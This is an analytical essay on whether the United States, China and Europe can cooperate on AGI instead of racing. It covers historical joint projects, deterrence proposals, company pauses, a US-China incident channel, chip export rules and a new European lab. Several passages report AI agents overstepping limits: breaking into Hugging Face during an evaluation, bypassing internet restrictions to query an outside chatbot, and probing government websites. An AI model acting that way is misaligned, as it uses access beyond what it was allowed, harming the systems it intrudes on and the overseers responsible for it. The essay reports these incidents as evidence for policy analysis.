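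Members' votes depended on how much they were likely to use the system, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes. Its share would fall as other countries joined, but the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5 per cent, so nothing could pass against its wishes. On fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed the support of members holding a further 12.5 per cent. Forethought points out that Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so some Europeans had to agree. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement, so Europe could only delay these decisions. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

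American predominance then declined, as the allies had intended. They had accepted the interim terms on condition that all parties would renegotiate them, because they expected their own technology to improve. Under the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, the United States could hold no more than 40 per cent of the votes, and COMSAT had lost management of the system by 1979. A similar bargain over AGI would be riskier for America's allies, because they might have little left to bargain with when the new talks began.

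Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965, eight months after the interim agreement, but COMSAT had ordered the satellite before the agreement existed. The American telephone company AT&T had been planning its own network of satellites in lower orbits, and Forethought thinks letting it go ahead would probably have been the fastest way to an international system. The US government preferred satellites that stay above one point on the equator, which took longer to develop but needed simpler ground stations that poorer countries could afford. Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969, about two years later than the signatories of the 1964 agreement had hoped. International ownership seems to have affected which technology the world got more than how soon it arrived.

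The Americans kept the negotiations out of the United Nations, partly because they expected the Soviet Union to delay them there. The Soviet Union and eight allies set up their own network, Intersputnik, in 1971, with one vote for each member, but it stayed small. Most Soviet long-distance calls were within the country, so the Soviet Union had little reason to compete hard for a global network. An excluded rival in AI would be closer to the frontier and would want the technology much more.

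### What AGI has in common with these projects

The Human Genome Project finished early and Intelsat was only modestly late. Both relied on technology that already worked, at least in outline, while much of ITER's technology was new. They also gave work to whoever could do it well. Five large centres did most of the public genome sequencing, and Intelsat's members received contracts in proportion to their investment only if their price and quality were competitive. ITER assigned the making of parts by country. A joint AGI programme that promised each member a share of the engineering would probably be slower than one that shared the votes or the profits.

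The faster projects also had rivals. Competition from Celera sped up the genome project, and competition with the Soviet Union and AT&T sped up the founding of Intelsat. INTOR had no competitor, and its participants met for years without designing a reactor. This complicates the idea that cooperation can bring safe AGI sooner without worsening the race, because the two fastest projects were urgent partly because of a race.

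None of the five projects deliberately slowed the technology it was developing. ITER has been slow, but this does not hold back private companies, which can carry on without it. The genome project came closest to funding safety work alongside capability. Its American funders set aside 3 to 5 per cent of their budgets to study ethical, legal and social questions, such as whether employers might discriminate on the basis of a genetic test. The sequence was ready in 2003, and Congress banned such discrimination in 2008. The five-year delay was tolerable because genetic tests spread slowly.

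Rivals cooperated most easily where little military or commercial advantage was at stake, as in particle physics, or in fusion after 1956. AGI offers plenty of both, so it is more like satellites and the genome. Like the genome project, AGI development also produces data that is easy to copy and send. Chatham House adds that computer chips are modular, so an AI laboratory could expand much faster than CERN, where more than 10,000 scientists and engineers spent a decade on the LHC. A joint AGI programme might therefore avoid ITER's delays, but the same features that would speed it up would also help outsiders copy its work or start a rival project like Celera's.

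### The projects that failed

CERN and the space station also make international cooperation look more reliable than it is, because they are famous partly for having survived. Europe's first attempt at a joint space rocket failed, and it is much less well known. Seven countries founded the European Launcher Development Organisation in the early 1960s. Britain built the first stage, France the second and West Germany the third, and each country managed its own part. The complete rocket, Europa, never put a satellite into orbit, and the members abandoned it in the early 1970s.

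A project's survival also doesn't show that it succeeded. ITER has survived partly because its treaty gives Europe, as host, no right to withdraw. The sample also leaves out every project that governments discussed but never started. If governments agree to cooperate mainly when the stakes are low or one country can set the terms, then the projects that exist are disproportionately the easy ones. In a joint AGI programme that included both the United States and China, the stakes would be high and neither country could set the terms.

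## Would one country's lead be a safer way to buy time?

If the United States and China can't agree to build AGI together, one of them could instead try to get so far ahead that it can slow down without being overtaken. Several American officials and AI executives favour some version of this plan. Critics reply that trying to get ahead would create more danger than the lead could remove.

### The case for getting ahead

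Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), which reportedly influenced American policymakers. He expects superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and fears that it could keep a totalitarian government in power permanently. He therefore wants the United States to compete fiercely, but he also presents its lead as a safety measure. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that the country could "cash in" part of a healthy lead, for example by doing extra alignment work while AI is rapidly improving itself. He thinks the United States could then negotiate from strength and oversee an international safety regime.

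This fits the race models in which a larger lead allows more safety, and it gives even someone who fears misaligned AI a reason to oppose a joint programme. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead of China and wants to pause for six months to finish its safety work. It can pause alone and still be three months ahead, even if China keeps working throughout. But suppose a joint programme has given China enough technology to cut the lead to four months. If both countries promise to pause for six months and China secretly carries on, China ends up two months ahead.

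The same example also shows a weakness in the argument, because a rival that keeps working gains six months on a paused leader whether or not it has promised to stop. The promise does harm mainly if the leader makes concessions to get it or trusts it enough to pause for longer than its lead. Distrust of China is therefore a good reason not to share technology with it, but a much weaker reason to refuse a mutual pause shorter than the American lead.

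American officials have said more about winning than about what to do with a lead. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, and in September 2026 President Trump proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues see little sign that his administration cares whether superintelligence would be aligned. Aschenbrenner's plan works only if a government so intent on gaining a lead would later give up some of it.

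In November 2026 Amodei still called a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he wants democracies to slow down while they are ahead. According to The Decoder, his June essay describes cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that would use supply chains and export controls to keep autocracies out.

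### What a national project would add

A Manhattan Project for AGI would not need to raise much more money. *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, published in Time in August 2025, put five American companies' yearly spending on data centres at that of a dozen Manhattan Projects. The government could add authority over those companies. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether to centralise, points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and lets the president control the distribution of scarce materials and services. The president might use it to reserve the computing power that frontier training needs, which would end rival American projects without nationalising any company. Lawyers dispute whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts.

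A single project could also use the country's full lead over China, since it would have no American rival close behind. It would still need a way to decide when to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests setting risk thresholds in advance and letting both technical staff and leaders call an emergency pause. Staff would have to present a safety case before each new stage, and Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of new models. Staff would test for dangerous capabilities at regular intervals and each time the effective computing power behind a model grew by a set factor. When she wrote, that factor was two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind. For urgent warnings, she recommends copying CRITIC, an American intelligence system that in its first year cut the time critical messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half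 hours to less than one.

These rules would face political pressure against pausing, which Hadshar and Davidson expect in a project set up to beat China, and a president might overrule the board. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the leadership to keep the option of abandoning rapid AGI development altogether. She also wants a plan for using a decisive advantage without violence or threats to other countries' sovereignty, but concedes that this may be impossible.

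### Is racing in the racer's own interest?

The case for racing assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it gains a *decisive strategic advantage* (enough power to dominate everyone else), that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that at least one rival is racing or is likely to start. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a bad idea even if all four assumptions are true. They then dispute two of them, that AGI would give its controller a decisive advantage and that a rival is racing or likely to start. They consider only a country's own interests, so their argument doesn't require governments to care about the rest of humanity.

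The table shows one country's payoffs at each step of their argument. Higher is better, and they intend only the order of the numbers to matter.

| | The case for racing | Racing is more dangerous | Winning brings less | Cooperation adds benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither country races** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| **Only this country races** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| **Both race** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Only the rival races** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

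In the first column, racing is best whatever the rival does. The second column adds the dangers of a race, several of which could arise without misaligned AGI. Fast autonomous weapons could attack the systems that control nuclear forces. AI could find hidden missiles and submarines, tempting one side to strike first and the other to put its weapons on hair-trigger alert. Military decisions could happen too fast for a hotline call to help. Racing also makes safety research less useful, because much of it consists of tests for whether a system is dangerous, and the results are little use to a developer that can't stop. All this makes a mutual race worse, but each country still does better by racing.

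The third column reflects doubts that one country could achieve dominance. AI may improve gradually, so that being one step ahead doesn't give a country power over its rivals. To dominate, it might need AI at level 30 while its rival is at level 15. A lead that large is hard to gain when rivals can copy or steal the leader's work. On a five-level security scale, where level five can withstand the most determined operations by the strongest states, observers generally put AI companies at level two or three. A rival that feared subjugation might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

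Rapid self-improvement in AI systems could still put one country far ahead of its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its systems, in which case no country would have the advantage. This is a good reason to fear an attempt at dominance, but it doesn't show that the attempt would fail. Their doubts about dominance also count against Aschenbrenner's plan, because a leader that cannot dominate its rivals may be unable to impose a safety regime on them.

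They conclude from the third column that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs, a country that races does equally well if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a cautious government would still race. The case for restraint therefore depends on the last column, where cooperation makes mutual restraint worth 5 instead of 3. Each country now does best by doing what the other does. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 5*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above one third. The exact threshold depends on the illustrative payoffs, but the two sides disagree about some threshold of this kind.

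Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think cooperation is realistic because Cold War rivals managed it and because a race endangers even the winner. Countries could check one another's compliance and punish cheating, perhaps with severe economic sanctions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit there are few concrete proposals for enforcement, and they don't estimate how likely an agreement is. Governments that understood the danger might well want to cooperate, but the 1946 talks failed even though both sides knew what a nuclear weapon could do.

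They also set aside the possibility that a mutual race is worse than letting the rival win alone, which could strengthen their case. The payoffs are based on the opposite assumption, but someone who thinks a race carries a serious risk of extinction, and that extinction would be much worse than foreign domination, may put the mutual race below 0. If the other payoffs stay as they are in the last column, that person should hold back even if the rival is certain to race.

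### Is China racing?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that the two countries were in a race to AGI in 2025. They observed that governments invested relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many frontier models had public weights. If they are right, an American sprint to AGI could prompt the other country to start racing.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, though two of its three authors also wrote the earlier paper. Rendall and colleagues find no sign in China's public statements or behaviour of a bid to reach superintelligence first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the story of such a bid almost entirely to people and organisations linked to the United States. They also doubt that Washington has raced consistently, since it has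 loosened its chip export controls. From outside, a secret Chinese project might look much the same as no project, so this evidence is better support for the view that a race isn't inevitable than for the view that none is under way. Even if China isn't racing, it could still catch up with a leader that stops.

The three risks in the title are that the United States loses the race, that the race starts a war, and that humanity loses control of AI. On war, Rendall and colleagues add that because AI capabilities are so hard to measure, both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. *Time* describes a war game in Paris in which players representing the United States blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator judged that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. Because that outcome depended on the moderator's judgement, it only illustrates the fear that the race could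 lead to war.

Rendall and colleagues also question how Aschenbrenner's plan would end. For it to succeed, China would have to let the United States build superintelligence without attacking, and then either accept American terms or be disarmed with tolerable losses. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator inside the United States. The alternative that Rendall and colleagues propose includes sharing solutions to alignment, which a country can do without giving up its lead. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because the theft or accidental use of a Soviet bomb would have endangered Americans too.

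### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Some opponents of racing would rely on threats instead of trust. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, propose this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain, states would threaten to disable any project that aimed at superintelligence. They would begin with covert sabotage, move to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. If every state expected this response, none would try to build superintelligence.

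Hendrycks and colleagues think such threats would be cheaper and more reliable than trying to win. They fear that officials in a race would accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. If they are right, a large lead is dangerous because it makes the leader the obvious target. A national AGI project in a few known data centres would be especially exposed.

Deterrence would probably be temporary. Attacks on data centres don't stop researchers from finding better algorithms or making better chips, so developers may eventually be able to surpass today's most advanced systems without huge, visible sites. The threats could also become more violent. If AI companies learn to resist sabotage and cyberattacks, only missiles will be left, and a state might fire them at a data centre in the mistaken belief that its rival was training an advanced system there. Dung and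 Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a state preparing to defeat powerful enemies has reason to build AI that seeks power, although they think states might build such AI anyway.

Another objection is that every government must believe the threat. Rendall and colleagues expect many officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over a computing project that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself might provoke a similar crisis. So the threat may be too weak to restrain anyone early on, and may become believable only when a mistake would be most dangerous.

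Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remain undecided about deterrence because an AGI race would also raise the risk of nuclear war. They suggest that deterrence might work alongside cooperation by giving countries time that cooperation would help them use better, unless the threats create so much hostility that cooperation becomes impossible.

### Do developers spend their leads on safety?

No government has yet led an AGI project, so the best evidence about how leaders behave comes from companies. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This supports the claim that a developer needs a lead to be careful, but it doesn't show that a developer with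 a lead will be careful.

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026, both times after a problem. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in deployment-focused reinforcement learning, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

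In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the decision to an agent that got around its internet restrictions on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. In a later statement, OpenAI mentions neither and describes the pause as time for safety and security work "at a real competitive cost". The pause may well have set OpenAI back, but it shows how a developer reacts to an incident, while Aschenbrenner's plan needs a leader that stops before one. OpenAI also complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories keep to comparable standards, and it asks for shared ones, so evidently the experience of pausing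 has not persuaded it that a lead is enough.

Anthropic's delay of its next model comes closer to a chosen pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one prompted the delay. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest American rival, six weeks uses up nearly half of that lead. Against a Chinese rival six to twelve months behind, it uses up only about 12 to 23 per cent. Supporters of a national project could fairly reply that companies are a poor test of their idea, because domestic competition prevents any one company from using the full national lead.

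Anthropic seems to be using the time partly to protect its lead. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, has set up highly restricted computing clusters and has fixed over 18,000 security issues. Better security makes the world safer, since a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards. But it also keeps Anthropic's methods from its competitors, so the company might have wanted much of this work even if it cared only about winning.

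Outsiders can't check most of these claims. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is finished. Anthropic also continued to release products, including two new models on 9 November. However, its share prospectus of 26 October had disclosed a delay of more than a month as a business risk. A false statement in a prospectus could bring legal trouble, so even Tech Trenches believes the company delayed something.

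The largest loss of lead time may have come earlier, when Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that this probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But a developer can still use a model it withholds from customers to build the next one. Anthropic has since adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for that purpose, though research on alignment and security is exempt and the company itself decides what counts.

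### What evidence would favour each side

The disagreement is about how leaders would use their time, whether they could keep their lead, and how China would react. Future events could provide evidence on each.

| | Would favour seeking a lead | Would favour cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **Use of the lead** | Developers further ahead choose longer pauses, which outsiders can confirm | Developers stop only after incidents, however far ahead they are |
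| **Durability of the lead** | Rivals stay well behind during a long pause | Theft or copying closes the gap within months |
| **China's response to an American sprint** | Its plans hardly change | It merges or speeds up its AGI projects |
| **China's response to American restraint** | It uses the time to catch up, or cheats on a small agreement | It accepts a matching limit that both sides can check |

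The companies' pauses provide evidence only on the first row. They suggest that a lead of a few months can allow a few weeks of deliberate delay, much less than Aschenbrenner's plan might need. On the second row, the short lag of open models favours cooperation, but it doesn't show how rivals would fare during a long pause. The last two rows matter most for the choice between racing and cooperating, and they are the hardest to test safely. A short, limited pause that China could verify would be a low-risk way to start, because the United States would lose little if China failed to match it. Anthropic could also provide more evidence on the first row by letting the outside evaluators who now work inside the company publish the planned and actual start dates of its next training run.

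## What are governments doing together now, and has it slowed the race?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to keep talking about AI risks and to warn each other about incidents, but they haven't tried a matching pause, even a short one. In December seven European countries announced a joint AI laboratory. These efforts are too recent to show what cooperation can achieve in the long run. If they were already easing the race, however, we would expect some government to have given up an advantage, lifted a restriction or stopped talking about winning.

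### The incident channel

American and Chinese officials discussed AI shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September. Officials from the two countries had also met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president, though *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls the recent talks their first AI dialogue. At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House and China's State Council announced this in almost identical words, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), except that the American version replaced "AI" with "super intelligence", Trump's new name for AI of all kinds. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House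 claimed both leaders had agreed to the American term.

The United States and China promised to share warnings and opinions, but not technology. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to require a warning, or what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security.

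Experts who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, suggested more specific triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent got into a Chinese website but did no damage, a warning would be required under Triolo's trigger but not under Chan's.

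Before a warning can be sent, a company must also notice the incident and tell its government, which must decide whether the other country needs to know. Triolo says both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and probably technical staff to run the channel. Even then, the company may not know at first what has happened. According to OpenAI's own report, its agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but the company did not work out until 20 July that they were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, the US government could have spent a week denying American involvement in good faith.

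The channel would mainly help by stopping one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. That could prevent a war, but it gives neither country a reason to develop AI more slowly. A warning may also reveal something about what a country's AI can do. If a government reports that an agent escaped from a secure test environment, its rival learns that such agents exist and roughly how capable they are. In the race models, such information can make close rivals hurry. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

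American officials do not want the arrangement to expand. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

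### The Shenzhen meeting

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages American relations with China, gave a speech on 10 November, before the leaders met again in Shenzhen. He said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would go well beyond warnings, since each side could learn how to find faults in its own models. Bessent did not say whether they would share only test procedures or also the riskier techniques for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities. He also said that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China.

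Trump and Xi met on 19 November, alongside a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. He counted this among the main achievements of the trip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA reported that neither government included it in any written statement. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi urged the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This is consistent with Bessent's account but much vaguer.

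The leaders could have put the Shenzhen understanding in writing, since on the same day they joined Vladimir Putin in a written declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). In November 2024, after Biden and Xi met in Lima, both governments published statements that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding may have been left unwritten because it covers far more decisions than the one in Lima.

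The agreement would be hard to enforce even if it were written down. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have not decided which operations are "major", how much human participation is enough, or how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. An officer with ten seconds to approve a target is technically involved in the decision, and a foreign government has no obvious way to tell that officer from one who takes an hour.

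The understanding is still worth having if it makes either army more careful, because decisions made at machine speed are among the dangers of a military AI race. But it restricts only how countries use AI, not how fast they develop it. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

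Trump went further on 20 November, when he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This was a change for a president who had argued that regulation would help China win. But that same week in Shenzhen, he had promised to block "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two positions are consistent if he will accept rules he makes with Xi but not rules made by a larger group of countries. If so, a bilateral limit on AI is conceivable while he is president, but a United Nations treaty is not.

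At the time of the Shenzhen meeting, the two sides still had to settle the details of the incident channel they had promised in September, according to *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a report in the Brazilian magazine *Veja*. In September they had also promised another session of their dialogue in November, but it is unclear whether officials held one or only the leaders talked. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the Miami summit of the G20, a group of large economies.

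### New chip rules in the same week

While Bessent prepared for Shenzhen, his department was working on new restrictions on access to advanced AI chips. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued it for them. The bureau filed it on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi.

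American law already limited which chips companies could ship to China, but Chinese developers could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. The rule now requires an exporter to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres networked to share work count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a large job between them.

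The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might get 40 per cent of that in practice, so 750 chips would do roughly 10²⁵ operations in a year. They would need more than a century to reach 10²⁷, the point at which the Intelsat plan would start to restrict training. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips to run a business or do modest research, but not to train a frontier model.

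Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that the chips will end up in China. Exports to companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporters report them. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule loosens controls in one respect by formally abolishing most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, including its special export category for model weights. No administration had enforced the Diffusion Rule, so this probably changes little. But it leaves American controls focused mainly on the machines that train AI, and less on the trained models that a thief or customer could copy.

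The new restrictions probably slow Chinese developers and so lengthen the American lead. That could help safety if American developers used the extra time to work on it, but the rule doesn't require them to. The restrictions also give China more reason to make its own chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they may buy, because they were trying to develop alternatives, though he thought they were "probably many years behind". Trump, who would prefer to sell China only older chips, acknowledged that China will make whatever the United States refuses to sell. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators mostly expect further curbs to make their industry more self-sufficient.

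Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, told the Chinese paper Global Times that Washington wants to manage risks together with China while keeping its own technological advantage. Trump's press conference of 20 November supports this reading. He talked about joint guardrails, and he also said, "Whoever wins SI wins."

The government might well have issued the same rule if it had never spoken to China about AI, so none of this means the dialogue has failed. Morrison Foerster connects the rule with worldwide attention to chip smuggling and an expected inquiry by Congress, and Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned over his relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. The meeting in Shenzhen went ahead three days after the bureau filed the rule, so the two countries can evidently discuss AI risks while restricting each other's technology. That makes the dialogue more durable than it might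 have been, but it also means neither side has yet had to give anything up for it.

The rule might also help create the kind of records that any future agreement to limit training would need. Exporters and data centres must now find out who owns their customers, and Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose the chips they import and the power they use. But the current purpose of these records is to keep chips from China, so China would be unlikely to trust them.

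### A European laboratory

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the support of the European Commission. It will combine public computing power with private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Of the agreements governments have made so far, it is the closest to the proposals for a "CERN for AI".

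According to Libnanews, a Lebanese news site, a non-profit company will run the laboratory, and a consortium of states will own the company. The consortium, which takes a legal form the EU created for shared digital infrastructure, will pool its members' public computing capacity. The company will hire the researchers, choose the projects and allocate computing power to them. An advisory committee of scientists and entrepreneurs, serving as individuals, will help choose the leaders, set the first research directions and write the rules for using public resources. Other countries may join.

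This design avoids ITER's main weakness. The members will contribute computing time and the laboratory will decide who uses it, so no country has a claim to a particular piece of the work. But the organisers have not yet said how many hours each country will provide, and countries that contribute more may want more influence over how the hours are used.

The French presidency values the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion, but not all of this is cash. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years in a mixture of money, computing time and help from engineers, and the organisers haven't revealed how much of this will be money. The partners include AMD, an American chipmaker, and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of a German retail group. Even counting the non-cash support, EFAI is starting with a small fraction of the budget that the Centre for Future Generations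 proposed for its European institution.

The seven governments are also studying whether to provide 100 million hours of processor time a year for five years, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. If these were all H100s working at the same efficiency as before, they could do about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. That is a lot of computing for research, roughly fifteen times what a Chinese company may rent under the new American limit. But even if the laboratory used a whole year's allowance on one model, the model would reach only about a seventh of the Intelsat plan's threshold. The laboratory also intends to support many projects, and Libnanews notes that the most demanding experiments need enough processors in one place.

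### Does Europe's cooperation add a competitor?

EFAI's first themes are models of the physical world, which predict how a scene will change after an action, simulation, new learning methods and tools to speed up scientific research. The laboratory's leaders will choose the specific programmes. AGI is not itself a theme, but some of this work could lead towards it. Some researchers think models of the physical world are a more promising route to AGI than chatbots, and new learning methods might be useful to every developer. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes the laboratory's purpose as working on frontier models and reducing dependence on American and Chinese suppliers. Libnanews does not list safety research among the themes.

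Pooling can reduce or increase the number of rivals, depending on what the members would have done separately. If France and Germany had each been about to build a frontier laboratory, a joint one would leave one fewer team in the race. But most of the seven had no such plans, and the announced design doesn't require anyone to stop their own work. Mistral, the French company that leads European AI development, is expanding. EFAI therefore looks more like an additional team than a merger, though it is small for now and it isn't clear that it has the same goal as the others.

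Politicians talk about EFAI as part of a race. Dariusz Standerski, a Polish deputy minister, said that the world's next AI breakthroughs must be made in Europe as well as used there (Super Express, *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*). At the close of the Paris summit where the governments launched EFAI, President Emmanuel Macron said, "we can win this race and we want to win this race" (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

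Macron was speaking about European AI in general. The companies at the summit may matter more to the race than EFAI. Eight of them, including Airbus, Siemens, Mistral and ASML, promised to work together on projects to speed up European AI. Digi24's *Opt giganți industriali se aliază pentru a câștiga cursa AI* reports that one project is a large European cloud provider with enough computing power to train advanced models. Mistral and ASML will develop that computing capacity. If they succeed, a European developer could train frontier models without getting computing power from an American company.

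The summit also shows how one country's restrictions can lead others to join the race. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, justified the investments by pointing out that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year. On 20 November, Trump had said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. Policies meant to protect the American lead over China therefore give allies a reason to build their own AI, which adds competitors. But Europe's independence is still limited, since one of EFAI's founding partners is an American chipmaker.

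EFAI's commitment to open science could reduce its effect on the race or increase it. A laboratory that publishes everything cannot easily gain a lead. But American and Chinese developers could use its results too, and they have far more computing power. A better learning method from Paris might therefore bring AGI closer without Europe being the one to build it. Much will depend on the licences for results and models, which the founders have yet to decide. The founders also hope that researchers will start companies, which would give the researchers a reason to keep the most valuable results private. The laboratory is due to begin work in the second quarter of 2027, so any effect on the race so far can only have come from the expectations it creates.

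### Institutes, scientific panels and a Chinese alternative

Larger groups of countries cooperate mostly on measuring AI and describing its risks. The most technical of these groups is the network of national AI institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. It has ten members, including the United States, the UK, Japan, Kenya and the EU, but not China. In December 2025 it dropped the word "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It still publishes guidance, but its last known joint model test was in July 2025. Its members share test methods but have not agreed to delay models that do badly on the tests.

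The International AI Safety Report includes more of the rivals. About thirty countries, including China, have nominated advisers to it. Governments commissioned the report at the first AI safety summit, in Britain in 2023. Yoshua Bengio leads the more than 100 experts who review the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how to manage its risks. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report is unlikely to help anyone build AGI, because it relies on published research. It can give governments a common set of facts, but it makes no policy recommendations, and the United States endorsed only the first edition.

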